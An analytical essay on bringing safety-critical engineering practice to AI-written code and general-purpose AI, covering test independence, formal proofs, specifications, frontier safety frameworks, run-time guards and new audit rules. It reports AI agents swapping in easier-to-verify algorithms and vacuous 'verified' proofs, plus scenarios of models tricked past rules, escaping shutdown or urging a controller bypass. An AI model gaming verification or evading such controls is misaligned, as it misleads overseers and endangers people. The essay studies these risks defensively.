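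A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model gets one requirement in 100 wrong, and its tests would catch 90% of those errors if they were independent of the code. One requirement in 1,000 would then end up with an undetected error. If half the errors come from misreadings that the tests repeat, the figure is

0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055,

or 5.5 in 1,000.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models detect faults when they write tests after faulty code. They had five models write programs for three sets of programming tasks, kept the faulty programs whose faults were not too obvious, and then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without the code. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't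 remove the difference. Both figures are low, though most of the models were small.

Engineering calculations show the same pattern. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined about 250 programs that AI agents had completed but got wrong. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own check shared an error or an untested assumption. In one case, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a material in both the program and the expected results. The program passed all its tests but failed four of five independent checks.

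Using several models to write the same program improves reliability, but the gain is limited because the programs fail together more often than chance would predict. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

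Two reviews seem to catch more errors when different models do them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The researchers chose that comparison after the experiment, and it is among the more favourable ones, so the true benefit may be smaller.

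According to Pothon, DO-330's supporting guidance addresses this problem for ordinary tools by suggesting that separate teams develop the tool and its checker, or that the two use different technical approaches. He adds that they shouldn't share code libraries. Models from two companies have separate developers but are trained on much of the same public code, which is a little like sharing a library. A company would get more independence by having a person write the tests from the requirements, or by using a checker that works in a completely different way.

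### Checking AI-written code with formal tools

*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a model checker originally built for embedded C code. Cordeiro is its lead developer. The tool follows a program's loops for a fixed number of steps, turns the result into a formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks a stated rule, such as never reading past the end of a table. If the solver finds one, a language model can propose a repair, and the model checker checks the code again. This search can miss a fault that appears after the fixed number of steps, so the tool can also prove some rules for any number of steps.

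*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes a similar loop for AI-written Java. The software translates the code into formal models and checks them, and the developer never has to read the models. Wei and Zhu found that this produced evidence relevant to DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and call it a step towards certification. Under the rule for tools, though, somebody would have to qualify the translation and checking software, because a mistranslated program could pass the checks.

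### Replacing code review with proofs

In a more ambitious proposal, people write a specification in a formal language, and the AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every input. A proof assistant such as Lean or Coq then checks each step of the proof. The part that does the checking, called the kernel, is small and rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. People would need to review only the specification and the checker, and the AI would need no qualification because the checker verifies its output. The checker would need qualification if the company relied on it in place of other checks.

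AI has become very good at writing such proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the theorems of Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single theorem can take an expert days. The model had up to 30 attempts at each, with the checker's error messages as feedback, and it proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris and 217 more about Rust's standard libraries. Experts had already written the statements, and their own proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, though that wouldn't make its proofs less valid.

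Writing a whole program together with its proof is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. No agent completed the hardest ten. Newer models would probably do better, so the remaining technical obstacle may not last long.

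A proof covers only what people put in the specification. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. The new programs gave correct answers, but in an aircraft a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. A proof may also apply to a translation of the program rather than the program itself. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), software translates 2,045 Rust programs into Lean before the AI proves anything about them, so a safety argument would have to cover the translator as well as the compiler.

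### Errors in the specification

A specification can also be too weak. Suppose the drone's specification requires the software to command a manoeuvre whenever the track is valid and another aircraft is too close or converging. A program that always commands a manoeuvre meets this requirement, so the specification also has to define when the drone must not manoeuvre.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that the word "verified" can mislead. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs on a standard set of problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only properties such as whether they would eventually stop. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to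 a separately written specification.

The team's own method requires that reference, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. The paper illustrates the weakness with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof.

This objection is serious for critical systems because their accidents have mostly come from wrong or missing requirements, and seldom from code that failed to meet them. Proofs would strengthen the part of the process that already works best, which is making code meet its requirements. If the AI also writes the specification, a misreading that would have affected the code and tests can affect the specification and the proof instead.

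Proofs could still help with requirements indirectly. A specification is often shorter than the code, so reviewers could spend more time on each line. Writing it formally also exposes gaps, as it did when Zrelli and colleagues modelled the drone's requirements. While Vero was being prepared, attempted proofs exposed several errors in specifications and reference programs that manual review had missed. If AI produces code faster than people can read it, proofs may be the best way to keep the present standard of code verification.

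Proofs alone would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because a safety engineer would first have had to write into the specification that one faulty sensor must never make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

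## Applying these practices to general-purpose AI

Researchers disagree about how much safety-critical engineering can contribute to the safety of general-purpose models. The dispute is largely about how much engineers need to know beforehand about what a system should do. Engineers can work out in advance when a drone should dodge another aircraft, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model should do, because the same model may draft a contract and reconfigure a server.

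### Achiam's case for specifications

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI who later became its head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. Many people who worry about human extinction from AI had rejected those practices, and he called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such clever people had ever made. In 2022 he said the most important step was to write a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of application, how a model should behave and how much error is acceptable. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes both statements and explains why he disagrees.

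Aviation's accident record supports Achiam's choice of where to start, because aviation engineers are good at meeting precise requirements and most problems come from requirements that were never written. AI companies have also moved some way in his direction. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that they already write long documents about how a chatbot should respond to things such as medical questions or requests for help with a bioweapon. These documents grow as the models improve.

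But Achiam also wanted error tolerances. An assessor can hardly test a requirement like "the model should not give dangerous medical advice" until someone defines "dangerous" and sets a limit, such as one dangerous answer in 100,000.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there made guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere, though he didn't build high-reliability equipment himself.

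Those colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do. A sensor, for example, might have to report a measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise. Byrnes contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of.

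The engineers also knew the environment, including the temperatures, vibrations and radiation that the equipment had to survive. An AGI would work in a world that other AGIs were also changing, and it would act too fast for people to check its decisions.

Finally, the engineers understood the equipment well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, and they used tests to check that understanding. Suppose they calculate that a sensor should have 2 units of noise when cold, the limit is 10, and they measure 6. The sensor passes, but the engineers have missed something, and it may matter more in space. Nobody can calculate from a language model's weights how often the model will give bad advice, so there is no such prediction to compare with its test score. Interpretability research doesn't yet make that calculation possible.

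Byrnes still regards such understanding and the engineers' practices as the bare minimum, and thinks researchers must find some equivalent for AGI. His colleagues' instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun, and it did. People won't get a second attempt either if AGIs ever get an opportunity to take power irreversibly. He supposes that the specification would describe the AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how anyone would write it or test it. He also doubts that any AI company has the culture, the time or even the desire to do this work.

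The argument about understanding seems the strongest part of his reply. The argument about the task is weaker, because we often rely on people whose work we can't specify. A company's board doesn't know what its chief executive will do next year, but it can still forbid fraud and require a second signature on large payments.

### Forbidden outcomes and narrow tasks

Several commenters suggested specifying only what an AI must not do. One recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods list the unacceptable outcomes, then the system states in which events outside the system's control could cause them. If lightning must never strike a machine, for example, they design the system so that the machine is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

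Byrnes had anticipated such proposals. He argues that a clever AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough. Either way, nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys.

This is a good objection to relying on the list alone, but the list's length still matters. Even well-meaning people disagree about what counts as bad, and they can learn from a long list what its writers had in mind. Engineers can also enforce some prohibitions without the AI's cooperation. A model with no connection to a valve can't open it, however it interprets its instructions. Another commenter proposed an air-gapped switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable, but someone would have to realise in time that it was needed,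 and it wouldn't stop a copy of the model running elsewhere.

One commenter proposed seeking high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacking, and compared this to vehicle engineering, which makes cars safer without solving every problem they cause. Byrnes replied that a car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He argued that language models can likewise be very reliable in a particular situation but sometimes go badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. As evidence, he said that nobody had built one that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules.

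Whether a general-purpose model can be kept to situations it was tested for depends on how it is used. A company that uses a model to sort maintenance reports can test it on that kind of report and reject all other inputs, much as an operational design domain limits where a runway camera is used. A company that tells an agent to make money can't set such a limit, because the agent chooses which situations it enters.

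Another suggestion was to build a reliable system from many imperfect copies of an AI, with the good copies outvoting the bad. As with redundant programs, the benefit depends on the copies failing independently. A misleading document that fools one copy may well fool every other copy with the same weights.

Improving models gradually and testing each one before building the next may not avoid these difficulties. Byrnes compares this approach to testing smaller nuclear bombs to find out whether a full-sized one would ignite the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth and then a fifth of full power wouldn't show that the full-sized bomb was safe. His analogy fits irreversible harms. For smaller harms, trial and error has worked fairly well when people noticed the errors and could recover from them.

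### Frontier safety frameworks

Most leading AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, which describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in critical systems and don't develop AI, examined these frameworks in 2024.

Bloomfield and Rushby thought the frameworks drew the boundaries of the system too narrowly. The companies concentrated on malicious users of very capable future models and paid little attention to ordinary failures of models already in use. They wanted the companies to consider the whole service, including the people who use it in unexpected ways and the equipment that distributes updates. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Minor risks can also become intolerable if millions of people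 use the same model.

Their second criticism was that the methods were too weak. Companies relied on techniques such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is a good way to find faults, but finding none justifies very little confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, evaluators lack a theory that connects what they measure with what they want to know. They add that a company needs different methods, not just more diligent use of the usual tests, to reach the low failure rates needed for extreme risks.

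Bloomfield and Rushby also objected that companies responded to problems by adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They wanted a separately assured run-time monitor, or guard, as in other critical systems. They pointed to nuclear reactors, where protection systems need only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed picture of the core.

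Some companies have since added separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These are closer to guards, but they are usually learned models too, so assessors can't review them in the conventional way. Conventional guards also need something to measure, such as a reactor's temperature, which its designers know is dangerous at certain levels. No comparable measurement shows whether a conversation about chemistry is helping a student or a terrorist.

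### Guaranteed safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby made a partial exception for "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal that David Dalrymple and others published in 2024 and that a British government research agency, ARIA, took up in its Safeguarded AI programme. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
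- a verifier, which checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model

In a chemical plant, the world model might be a set of equations for heat and flow, and the specification might require a vessel to stay below 180°C. An AI could propose a pump schedule, and the plant would use it only if the verifier proved that the vessel would stay below that temperature. Nobody would need to understand how the AI had produced the schedule.

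Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal deals explicitly with only three of their eight steps of safety engineering: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case, the steps they consider most difficult and prone to failure. If nobody realised that a blocked vent could also make the vessel burst at 150°C, the verifier would approve a schedule that destroyed it.

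Byrnes's argument about unknown environments also applies here. Engineers have good equations for a cooling system, but nobody has equations for how a new business will affect its customers and competitors. The proposal therefore looks most promising for well-understood physical processes and much less promising for a general agent.

### Outside audits of frontier developers

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance and internal controls. The company must publish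 a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, gives more detail on auditors' access and independence. Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require them to work on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result.

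On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists them as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that some of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators.

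The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| | Aviation authority | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | The authority and engineers it authorises | An auditor hired by the developer | An auditor or evaluator hired by the developer |
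| What they compare it with | Airworthiness rules | The act and the developer's own framework | The developer's intentions for its controls |
| When | Before the product enters service | Every year from 2028 | At no stated interval |
| Access | Whatever the authority needs to make its finding | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Not defined |
| Result of a bad finding | The authority can refuse approval | A published report, and possible fines | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

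An aviation authority's power to refuse certification also helps it get access to records. An aircraft maker that won't show the FAA its test records doesn't get its certificate. The Illinois bill gives neither the auditor nor the state a comparable power over AI models. A developer must file a disclosure statement before it operates in Illinois, but this is a registration, not a safety approval. It could release several models between audits. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

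The developer also chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it can pass the audit by following a weak framework. Even so, Illinois gives auditors a legal right to see internal documents and requires the company to publish the auditors' findings, which is more than the accord does. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, doesn't require companies to publish the reports, and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

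Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but both problems are real. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated national security agreements with companies makes a more basic criticism. The pact can't be enforced, because its signatories say only that they "believe" companies "should" adopt the controls.

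### A language model that advises plant operators

Suppose the chemical plant with the reaction vessel gives its operators a language model. When an alarm sounds, an operator can ask it what has probably gone wrong and what to do. The model can't control any equipment, and a conventional controller stops the reaction if the vessel gets too hot.

Hazard analysis works well here because the plant's engineers know what can explode. Suppose operators ask 2,000 questions a year, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and operators act on a tenth of the dangerous answers. That gives

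2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.2

dangerous actions a year, or one every five years. If the controller fails to stop the reaction once in 1,000 times, an accident happens about once in 5,000 years.

But the model might advise an operator to bypass the controller, perhaps because the controller's sensor seems faulty. If one dangerous action in 100 is a bypass and every bypass leads to an accident, bypasses alone cause an accident every 500 years. The engineers should therefore require a second person who hasn't consulted the model to approve any bypass.

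Reviewers can read the code that passes sensor readings to the model and the plant's written instructions to the model. Zietsman proposes applying aviation's traceability rules to these instructions, because a document stays the same even when a model's answers vary. The plant would link each instruction to a way of checking it and state which changes require a new review. For example, an instruction never to recommend a bypass might have its own set of test questions, and installing new pumps would require a review. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it can't show that the model will follow the instructions.

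Checking the training data is less practical. The plant didn't train the model, and the supplier may not disclose the data. The plant can at least check the manuals the model uses and remove those for equipment the plant no longer has.

Engineers need about 3,000 test questions with no dangerous answer to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 250 hours to judge them all. That is feasible, though the plant would have to repeat much of the work whenever it changed the model. Making the questions realistic is harder, because serious emergencies are rare and the next one may not resemble earlier ones.

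Engineers can prove properties of the controller, whose task is simple, but nobody can prove that the model's advice is sound, because nobody can define sound advice mathematically. An air gap around a local copy of the model would keep intruders from changing its answers remotely, but bad advice would still reach the equipment through the operator.

A guard made of ordinary software could check part of the advice. If the model had to enter each recommendation on a form, with a pump number and a flow rate, the guard could reject values outside the permitted range, but it couldn't judge a sentence such as "this alarm is usually false". International guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions, but an operator with two minutes to act may in practice leave the decision to the model. The plant could reduce this danger by using the model for planning and training, and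 following written procedures in emergencies.

An audit of the model's developer would hardly help the plant. The Illinois law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model helps create a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Mistaken advice that led an operator to cause an explosion at the plant would meet none of these conditions. The plant's own engineers and safety assessors would have to decide whether the model was safe enough to use.
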